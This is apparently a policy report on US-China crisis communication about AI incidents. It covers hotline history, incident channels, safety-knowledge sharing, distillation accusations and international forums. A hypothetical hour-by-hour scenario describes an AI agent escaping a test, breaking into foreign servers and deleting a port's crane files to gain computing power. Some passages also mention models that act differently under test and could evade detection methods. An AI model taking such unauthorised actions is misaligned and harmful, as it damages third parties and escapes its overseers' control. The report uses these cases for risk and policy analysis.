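The first Moscow-Washington hotline used text, sent by teleprinter, so that each side had time to read a message before answering. Text would also suit China because Chinese officials below the top leadership usually lack the authority to talk to a foreign government in a crisis, according to Freeman and McFarland (2026) in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, and could face accusations of foreign influence if they did. Freeman and McFarland support Ruhl's idea of a text line with a button that confirms receipt, which a duty officer could press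 without committing the government to anything.

The button would also help with the lack of a set reply time, because the governments could promise to confirm receipt within minutes and leave the reply until their leaders had decided what to say.

Karson and Koh want a voluntary channel with no enforceable duties, which makes it easy to agree to. Ruhl prefers something closer to the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents and certain missile launches. He suggests an AI version could also cover large training runs. Including them would give each side more warning, but companies keep their training plans secret, and so do governments that see AI as a race.

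A government also cannot report AI incidents it does not know about. The nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow created in 1987 send short, formatted notices day and night, and people often suggest them as a model for AI. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) points out that those notices concern weapons the governments control. Frontier models belong to companies, and some recent hacking incidents became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that the nuclear model is pointless without regulation of AI companies.

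That goes a little too far, since a company that reports an escape gives its government something to pass on. Karson and Koh admit reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but they would start the channel anyway because it will take time to set up. Still, a rule that laboratories must tell their own government about an escape within hours would probably improve the channel more than any clause the two governments could negotiate.

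In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that the two sides review each incident afterwards, modeled on a 1998 agreement under which the two militaries meet to discuss maritime safety. Technical officials and industry representatives would take part, and could also agree on shared definitions. The reviews would give staff on both sides regular work, so they would already have spoken to each other before an emergency.

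### The Moscow lines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. According to Ruhl, the Soviet ambassador later recalled that his embassy gave its telegrams to a messenger and hoped he would go straight to the Western Union office. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following year.

The use of the hotline most relevant to AI came during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake, and the United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers who saw American warplanes heading for the battlefield might have assumed that the United States was joining the war. A warning about an AI incident would likewise explain an alarming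 event before the other side decides what it means.

Freeman and McFarland report that the United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline dozens of times during the Cold War. It is hard to say how much difference it made, because most of the messages remain classified, as Ruhl notes, and we can't know what would have happened without it.

In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three links between Washington and Moscow for cyber incidents: one for technical data between the two countries' computer emergency teams, one through the nuclear centres for urgent questions, and a telephone line between senior security officials. On 31 October 2016, a week before the American election, the Obama administration used the nuclear centres' link to warn Russia against interfering. NBC News reported that the message cited international law, including the law of armed conflict. Russia's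 answer was reportedly noncommittal, and WikiLeaks kept publishing emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman until the election.

The 2013 line delivered the US message to Russia, but the message was an accusation, and Russia had no reason to confess. This is only weak evidence against an AI channel, because a government that sends a warning about its own runaway AI agent is admitting a problem of its own rather than accusing the other side.

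### US-China calls that went unanswered

The record between Washington and Beijing is more worrying.

| Crisis | What happened when the United States called |
|---|---|
| 1999: American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001: an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
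| 2016: a Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020: China fears an American attack before the US election | The defence line worked, and General Milley reassured his counterpart |
| 2022: the Speaker of the US House visits Taiwan | The US defence secretary and General Milley could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused a call on the defence line |

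Most of these details come from Freeman and McFarland. Karson and Koh say that in the 2001 episode a call on the presidential line went unanswered, while Freeman and McFarland say the ambassador called and the foreign ministry eventually answered. In a fast-moving AI incident, a 12-hour delay might be as bad as no answer.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the silence. Chinese leaders suspect that crisis lines embolden the United States to operate near China, much as a seatbelt might embolden a driver to speed. Chinese strategists also see crises as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick call would waste. Lower-ranking officials won't speak until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

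The 2020 call succeeded because China thought it was in danger and wanted reassurance. Unofficial contacts had helped by telling the Pentagon about China's fears beforehand. The call's success gives some hope for AI warnings, since a government with an unknown intruder in its networks would want to know where it came from and how to stop it.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a less encouraging precedent. The United States said it had hit the embassy by accident, and Clinton called Jiang to explain and apologise, which is the kind of message the AI channel is supposed to carry. Jiang did not take the call, and China never accepted the explanation.

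### What happened to the 2015 accord on commercial hacking

The closest thing to a US-China agreement on behaviour in computer networks is the one that Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Washington on 25 September 2015. It had four main parts:

- Neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking in order to give its companies a commercial advantage.
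- Each would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious activity coming from its territory.
- Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this worked, with a hotline for disputes over particular requests.
- A group of senior experts would discuss broader rules for state behaviour.

The accord did not cover ordinary espionage, so it would still have allowed operations like the theft of records on about 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. The United States had discovered that theft earlier the same year, and American officials linked it to China.

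Commercial hacking seemed to fall. The security company FireEye (2016), in *Redline Drawn*, examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups it suspected were based in China. Active break-ins dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016.

However, FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the army and fighting corruption, which made it harder for military hackers to steal for private clients on the side. FireEye thought these pressures had together contributed to the decline.

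Some of the decline may also reflect better hiding, because China moved much of this work from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more careful. The timing makes it unlikely that the accord alone caused the decline, although it may have helped to prolong it.

American companies and officials soon alleged violations. In October 2015 CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the announcement. The US trade representative found in March 2018 that commercial intrusions were continuing. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. Britain and other allies also accused China of breaking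 its commitments, but China denied all the allegations.

The accord's hotline, which opened in 2016, did not prevent any of this. Ministers met three times under Obama and once under Trump, in October 2017, and then the meetings lapsed.

The incident channel would require each country to give up less than the accord did, because neither gains much from letting its own runaway agent damage the other's systems. But a broken promise would be harder to detect. A company whose designs have been stolen may find traces of the theft, whereas a government that receives no warning cannot tell whether the other side withheld one or had nothing to report.

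### A hypothetical accident, hour by hour

In this hypothetical case, an American laboratory is testing an AI agent and has mistakenly left it connected to the internet. It is 9pm on a Friday in Washington and 10am on Saturday in Beijing. The US Navy is exercising near Taiwan.

- **Hour 0:** The agent needs more computing power to finish its task. It breaks into a shipping company's servers in Singapore and uses passwords it finds there to enter the computers of a Chinese port.
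- **Hour 2:** To free up space, the agent deletes files that the port's cranes depend on. Loading stops. Engineers suspect a software fault.
- **Hour 4:** The engineers find the intruder and trace it to a rented American server. It made no effort to hide, which suggests an accident or a careless criminal. But the port also supplies the Chinese navy, and the exercise makes an attack more plausible.
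- **Hour 6:** A member of staff at the laboratory notices strange traffic and stops the agent. The logs list hundreds of addresses, and nobody has yet connected one of them to a port.
- **Hour 9:** After arguing with its lawyers, the company calls CAISI.
- **Hour 10:** Washington sends a message. It says that a company's agent left a test, that no government body directed it, and that the matter is still under investigation. It lists the port accounts that the agent used.
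- **Hour 11:** A duty officer in Beijing confirms receipt but does not reply.
- **Hour 14:** The port's engineers find that the list matches their records and includes two accounts they had missed. They close both.
- **Hour 24:** Chinese leaders meet with the message and the engineers' findings in front of them.

The most dangerous period is from hour 4 to hour 9, when China has evidence of an American attack and the US government knows nothing. Faster reporting by the company would shorten that period, but a faster hotline would not. If Beijing had asked at hour 5 whether the intruder was American, an honest official would have had to say he did not know, which sounds evasive. It therefore helps that the experts quoted by The Jerusalem Post include "still under investigation" among the things a government could say.

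A calculation shows how much the message should change China's mind. Let p be the probability, before any message arrives, that the incident was an accident. Let a be the chance that Washington would send a warning after a real accident, and f the chance that it would send a false one to cover an attack. Once a warning arrives, the probability that the incident was an accident is pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

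Suppose that China initially sees a 50 per cent chance that an intrusion was an accident, and that Washington sends a warning for 80 per cent of accidents (a) and falsely claims an accident for 20 per cent of attacks (f). A warning then raises the probability of an accident to 80 per cent. If Washington made false claims for 60 per cent of attacks, a warning would raise it only to 57 per cent. The list of accounts matters because it helps the victim to lock the intruder out, which an attacker would rarely want. If Washington sent a true and complete list for only 5 per cent of attacks, and always included one in accident warnings, a warning with such a list would raise the probability to 94 per cent.

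Once a channel exists, the absence of a warning also becomes evidence of an attack. On the first set of numbers, it lowers the probability of an accident from 50 per cent to 20. A laboratory that waits a day to call its government could therefore make an accident look like an attack.

Some versions of the accident would happen too fast for any message to help. If the port had used a defensive AI that struck back automatically, the exchange could have escalated within minutes. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. A rule like hers would have to come before the hotline, because a hotline message only helps if someone has time to read it.

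The case would also be harder with the countries reversed. If the agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model, the developer would have no logs, and Beijing could truthfully say it knew nothing, but that would reassure no one. The channel works much better for models that a company runs on its own servers than for models whose weights it has released.

### Would warnings give away too much, or excuse too much?

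One objection is that a warning reveals weaknesses. Beijing would learn that an American laboratory had failed to contain a model, and roughly what the model could do. In the port case the warning would reveal little new, because the victim has already seen the agent at work and the message adds mainly addresses and times. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. But his advice does not help with near misses the other side never noticed, such as the false report about the Chinese ship, and governments will probably keep those to themselves.

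Fake warnings are a more serious worry. A state could sabotage a power grid and blame a runaway agent. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mutual mistrust as one of the main obstacles to the channel. However, the recipient can check the details of a warning against its own records before believing it, as the port's engineers did. The first false warning might still succeed, but if a state used the excuse often, nobody would believe it after a real accident.

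Even a true warning can serve as an excuse, because a company might run riskier tests if it expected a warning to settle the matter. This is close to the Chinese complaint about seatbelts. Al-Sayed similarly worries that a line between governments draws attention away from the developers who caused the problem. The two governments could reduce this risk by stating that a warning does not cancel any claim for damages. The warning would then affect whether the victim retaliates, but the company would still have to pay for the cranes.

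None of the replies helps if Beijing stops answering, as it has in most crises since 1999. A weekly test message would show, before a crisis, whether anyone at the other end was reading. Washington and Moscow have tested their hotline every hour since the 1960s.

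## What can be shared with a rival without giving away an advantage?

The United States and China could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how to check claims about a data centre, without giving up much. Other safety knowledge would strengthen the rival's models or inform its hackers, and the same document often contains both this knowledge and the kind that is safer to share.

Sharing safety research can help a competitor because a model that does what people want is also a better product. Many developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then train it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful text and better at following instructions, and a laboratory that learned the method from a rival would gain both benefits.

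Safety research can help attackers too. To find out whether a model could break into a bank, testers have to draw out its full hacking ability, and the methods they use would also work for a criminal. A description of how a laboratory contains its AI agents would show a spy where to look for gaps.

### Four dangers and four kinds of research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety:

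- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's networks would need details of those networks.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

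They then apply these dangers to four areas of research.

| Area | What the two sides would do | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | Agree on definitions, standards and good practice | Either side could push standards that favour its own companies | Easier |
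| Infrastructure | Share computers or software for safety research | The rival could use them to build stronger models, or tamper with them | Harder |
| Evaluations | Develop tests of what models can do | Ways of getting the best out of a model also improve it | Harder |

Verification is a good candidate for sharing because it usually confirms a claim without revealing anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest guarding against backdoors by developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults.

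The ranking rests on judgement rather than measurement, and it compares only the risks of cooperation, so work in a safe area could still achieve little. None of the 22 authors gives a Chinese affiliation, so the paper is mostly a Western view of what can safely be shared. They stress that infrastructure and evaluations need not be off limits, since both include harmless work.

One of their historical examples suggests a simpler test. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from being detonated without authorisation. Such a lock made a Soviet bomb less likely to go off by mistake without making it more destructive. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

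The closest AI equivalent is probably advice on keeping agents inside a test environment. It is less suitable for sharing, because a laboratory that trusts its containment may feel able to build riskier models, but an American port still benefits if a Chinese agent stays inside its test environment.

### An incident report

A short incident report meets all four criteria. If an agent has escaped from a test, the other government needs to know when it escaped, which addresses and accounts it used, and whether the laboratory has stopped it. This information doesn't help anyone build a better model, and the report can leave out the agent's instructions and the design of the test environment.

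Sharing is harder if the agent escaped through a software flaw that nobody knew about. The victim needs to know where the flaw is to fix it, but its government could then use the same flaw against others. The sender could tell the software's maker first and give the other government a temporary defence, such as switching off the affected service.

Bucknall and colleagues list incident standards among the protocols that rivals could develop together. The two sides would have to agree on what information goes to whom, and how serious an incident must be before they report it. At an October event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with incidents that are already public, which would postpone that negotiation.

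The two governments could, for instance, compare how each would have handled the accidental hack of Hugging Face. Neither would learn the other's secrets, but they would find out whether they mean the same thing by "loss of control" before they had to use the term in an emergency.

### A method for testing models

A testing method has several parts, and they carry different risks.

| Part | Safe to share? |
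|---|---|
| Software that runs tests and records results | Yes. Britain's AISI already publishes its own, called Inspect |
| Rules on how many attempts to allow and how to report uncertainty | Yes |
| Ways to detect that a model behaves differently during a test | Mostly, though a model could learn to evade a published method |
| The hacking or biology problems themselves | No. A developer could train on the answers, and some problems teach dangerous skills |
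| Techniques for getting a model's best performance on dangerous tasks | No |
| Full records of a strong model's reasoning | No. A rival could use them as training data |

Suppose a model solves 10 of 50 hacking problems with plain instructions, and 25 once testers give it better tools and prompts. The score of 25 is a useful warning, but a rival that had the tools and prompts could use them to improve its own model the same day. Something similar happened in public with the instruction to "think step by step", which testers still use and some developers have since built into their models. Even without the prompts, the test gives a developer a way to measure progress toward a better hacking model.

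Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, draws much the same line. He works at the Carnegie Endowment and is one of Bucknall's co-authors. He wants the two countries to discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave. He thinks they should not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge they feed into models in risky fields such as biology. He also wants American officials to consult the developers, who know best what would give away a trade secret.

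Much of the general knowledge about safety testing has already spread to China. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. The United States would give away less by discussing such tests now than it would have in 2024, when Chinese laboratories had done less of this work.

Bucknall and colleagues also point to early experiments with secure environments in which one side can run a test without revealing its data. If these become reliable, a Chinese laboratory could run an American hacking test on its model without seeing the questions, though both sides would still have to trust the computer running the test.

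### A newly found software flaw

A software flaw is the most dangerous of these things to share before a fix exists. Suppose an American model finds a flaw in a router that both countries use. If the US government tells the Chinese government at once, Chinese engineers can protect their routers, but Chinese hackers can also attack American ones. If it says nothing, both countries stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

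The Chinese and American governments each have reason to suspect the other's intentions. A Chinese regulation in force since 2021 requires makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying.

The usual way to share a software flaw is to tell only the maker, who then publishes a fix for everyone. Customers in both countries get the fix at the same time, and neither government has to trust the other. Hackers can still study the fix and attack organisations that are slow to install it, but they can do that whether or not the two governments talk.

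Current practice is far from direct sharing. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with Claude Mythos, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July, none of them Chinese. They also report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. A Chinese bank that runs the same software as an American one therefore has to wait for the public fix. The American and Chinese governments could still compare how they handle large numbers of AI-generated flaw reports, because explaining how to sort the reports doesn't reveal the flaws in them.

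### Should either side offer something in return?

Most American experts who favour talks want to keep chips out of them, but they disagree about whether the talks should be a negotiation.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the United States and China each describe how they test models for three kinds of risk (hacking, weapons, and errors that could damage infrastructure) and adopt whatever they find useful in the other's methods. The two countries would act in "parallel", an idea taken from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, so that neither's precautions depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a precedent, arguing that each president already wanted the policy and that they negotiated when to announce it.

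They apply the same reasoning to open-weight models. The United States and China could work on making such models safer, but if the United States pressed China to stop releasing them, China would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. The United States also encourages its own companies to release open models.

Singer rejects "chips for safety", a deal in which Washington would loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The exchange would be lopsided, because China would keep the chips even if it later dropped the commitments.

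MacCarthy and Schonander quote a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, for agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American models, while Washington keeps tightening export controls. It's hard to see why China would accept those terms. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes that the American and Chinese governments define red lines on AI hacking, biological risks, military escalation and the theft of models.

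James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control is the right model yet. According to China Daily, he thinks the two sides see the risks too differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He expects more from standards and guidelines.

The choice of what to share depends on whether a precaution is worth taking even if the rival doesn't take it. Suppose a country spends 1 unit on better containment and avoids 3 units of losses from accidents. It should improve containment whatever its rival does, so exchanging tips is enough to help it.

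Delaying a powerful model, by contrast, can give a rival an advantage. Suppose a delay by either country reduces a shared danger, which is worth 3 to each, but a country that delays alone loses 5 to its rival. Delaying alone leaves it 2 worse off. If both delay, neither loses ground and each gains 6. But each would gain 8 if only the other delayed, so neither can rely on a promise it cannot check.

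MacCarthy and Schonander's approach suits containment and other precautions that benefit whoever takes them. It could not produce a joint delay. That would need verification tools, which Bucknall and colleagues rank among the easier areas for joint research. Sheehan acknowledges this limit. At the October event, he hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition, with technical exchanges on secure test environments and on models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

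### Talks as a source of intelligence

Some former American officials support talks because the United States could learn about China from them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" because it shows where Chinese AI is going and what has failed. Without it, she asked, how could the United States understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it?"

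This argument holds even if the talks never produce an agreement, which makes it useful in Washington. It also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little. A delegation that admits a containment failure to help others avoid it has to worry that the other side is recording its weaknesses. Chinese officials can learn about American failures in the same way.

Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), written by Chinese scholars, puts more weight on avoiding misjudgement. It argues that AI systems are so opaque that a government may not be able to tell a malfunction from an attack. It proposes direct talks on crises, military AI and misuse, with broader rules left to international bodies. It lists American political divisions and a hard line on China among the obstacles, but no equivalent on the Chinese side, such as official secrecy.

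According to the Fudan scholars, the American sceptics include the Council on Foreign Relations, which believes China uses dialogue to delay American restrictions and gain time to catch up, and wants any talks to run alongside maximum pressure. They say the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sees no substantive basis for cooperation. It regards past technology talks with China as involving a lot of process but producing few results, which fairly describes the Geneva talks.

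A remark by President Trump gives some support to the worry about buying time. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that in November he suggested the Commerce Department might have held back chip restrictions on one company to avoid a "blow up" with China. But he was talking about relations in general, and the restrictions came anyway, three days before he met Xi. The sceptics' argument is stronger against a wide bargain than against a discussion of test environments, where delay gains China very little.

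How much the United States could lose also depends on how far ahead it is. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to China Daily. The Fudan scholars cite a gap of 2.7 per cent in March. These estimates use different tests, and CAISI's comparisons found longer lags in some skills, so the percentages are a poor guide to what any particular secret is worth.

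### The distillation dispute

A rival can learn a lot from a model's ordinary answers through distillation. A company sends a strong model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the New York talks, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial" scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens (pieces of words) from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably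 with the Chinese government's knowledge.

They described how the companies got around American limits on use from China. Resellers known as "transfer stations" passed on the requests and hid where they came from. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money. When a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that the White House had made a similar accusation, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had complained earlier about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Both companies compete with the firms they accused, but they can also see the requests sent to their own models.

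Some details in the advisory are weak. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. They list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, although OpenAI released it for anyone to download. They also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out. That is long enough to collect answers for a late stage of training, but leaves little time for anything more basic.

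These problems cast doubt on the agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of the companies' strategy, though not on the main charge. The agencies also published no evidence that the Chinese government knew.

China replied the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but credited China's progress to its own work, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the charges groundless, then mostly defended distillation, which its spokesperson described as a neutral technique in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson also accused Washington of double standards because some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

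That comparison is only partly fair, because Chinese developers who release open models generally let others build on them, whereas the advisory is about companies evading restrictions on closed models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms, but it also said China remained willing to discuss AI risks, and the September talks went ahead.

No other Five Eyes agency signed the advisory. The NSA's announcement listed only the FBI and CISA as partners, although the three agencies had called for a response that included allied nations. The State Department had sought wider support earlier in the year with a cable warning other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

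By contrast, Britain, Germany and Japan, among others, joined the April 2026 warning about Chinese networks of hijacked devices, as Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports. The allies have not explained the difference. One likely reason is that every company the agencies described as a victim is American. Another is that distillation breaks a company's terms of use but is not in itself illegal, so it fits awkwardly among warnings about break-ins.

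The dispute makes safety work harder. Safety researchers can use records of how a model reasons during a test, but distillers want them too, so American developers will be reluctant to share them. The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A Chinese researcher honestly testing an American model could then get distorted results without knowing it.

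### Chip limits and China's own controls

On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule against a common way around American chip controls. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips have been renting them in other countries' data centres. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China.

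The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk that chips will end up in China. It exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

The Korea Times also reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks, so Chinese negotiators are discussing safety with the head of a department that helped write the latest restrictions on Chinese companies. That makes it difficult to follow MacCarthy and Schonander's recommendation to keep chips and safety separate.

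China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

The rule also gives Chinese companies a reason to withhold safety information. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agent escaped from a rented data centre in Malaysia, an honest report would reveal where the laboratory trains its models, and perhaps that the data centre had no licence. Inspections of computing power raise the same problem, because an inspector might recognise smuggled chips.

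Washington could promise not to use incident reports to enforce its chip rules. American aviation has a similar policy: pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty. But the US government would be giving up evidence against companies it is trying hard to catch, so it would find the promise difficult to make and even harder to convince others to believe.

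China also has export controls. In August 2020 it restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations, the kind that picks videos for TikTok users, so companies need a licence to send it abroad.

If Beijing treated advanced AI models the same way, a Chinese laboratory would need its government's permission to give CAISI an unreleased model, but probably not to publish a paper on containment. American researchers may also have to check sanctions lists and export rules before working with Chinese colleagues. Such controls make it easiest to share what is already public.

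### What scientists have done without their governments

Scientists have fewer secrets to protect than officials and have found it easier to agree. The best-known unofficial channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval and carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own.

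In Venice that September, they called for research into verification. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice meeting when they introduce verification as a possible area for cooperation, so the idea has at least progressed from a statement to more detailed work. Their paper is not entirely independent of the dialogues, because two of its authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises them.

The red lines have had less visible effect. By late 2026, models could take over a well-secured test network without human help, which is close to what the Beijing participants wanted to rule out. Neither government had adopted their line as a limit.

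Ordinary research has produced more cooperation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and kept that position through the end of their data, which stop before 2023. Most American papers in the field still have no foreign co-author.

Chan argues that official talks matter because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top". Verification research will soon need such approval too. Scientists can design a method for checking how much computing power a training run used and test it on their own machines, but they need permission from the owner and the government to try it in a working Chinese or American data centre.

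## Which international bodies include both the allies and China?

The Five Eyes countries and China meet on AI at the summits that began at Bletchley Park, at the United Nations, in the G20 (which leaves out New Zealand) and in the international committee that writes AI standards. These bodies produce declarations, reports and voluntary standards, but none has set a binding limit on a frontier model. The government institutes that test such models cooperate in a separate network without China. The allies do not act as a bloc, and Australia, Canada and New Zealand have signed a text with China that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

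| Body | Members | Output | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments the host invites, usually including China and all five allies | Declarations and a scientific report | Political only |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, including Americans and Chinese | A yearly summary of research | None, and it may not prescribe policy |
| UN global dialogue | Every UN member | Discussion | None |
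| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, including those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and China | Technical standards | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires them |
| G20 | China and all the allies except New Zealand | Statements that every member accepts | Political only |
| Network of AI institutes | All the allies except New Zealand on its founding list, without China | Joint tests and shared methods | None over developers |

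### The summits since Bletchley Park

Britain hosted the first summit in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, including China and four of the five allies. New Zealand, the fifth, joined in October 2024. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people lose control of them. They promised to study the risks together, but each government kept the right to choose its own policies.

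China did not sign the summit's more practical agreement, a separate paper on testing new models for safety. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* reports that ten countries, including the United States and Britain, signed it along with leading technology companies. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", BusinessCloud reports.

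At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, all five allies signed the ministers' statement. China attended but did not sign. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), joined American and European companies in promising to publish plans for handling severe risks.

The allies split at the Paris summit of February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused, and its vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the statement was too vague on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

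India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). This time the United States and Britain signed the declaration, as did China, Russia, Canada and Australia (ThePrint, 2026). It was mostly about sharing AI's benefits. *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it, but that it contained no concrete commitments. That probably explains why the United States could sign.

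| Date | Text or body | Allies that joined | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Four, then New Zealand in 2024 | Yes |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement | All five | No |
| November 2024 | Network of AI institutes | All except New Zealand | No |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Yes |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | At least the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia | Yes |
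| November 2026 | Paris Call | Canada and Britain | No |

The most useful result of Bletchley is probably the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, including China and the five allies, named experts to advise on the first full edition, published in January 2025. A government that disputes a risk described in the report is therefore disagreeing with a document its own nominee helped to review. But the report relies on what developers and institutes publish, and it gives no one the power to demand access to a model.

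### What the United Nations can do

The UN General Assembly includes all five allies and China, and for a while the United States and China supported each other's resolutions on AI there. In March 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries use AI, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither resolution is binding.

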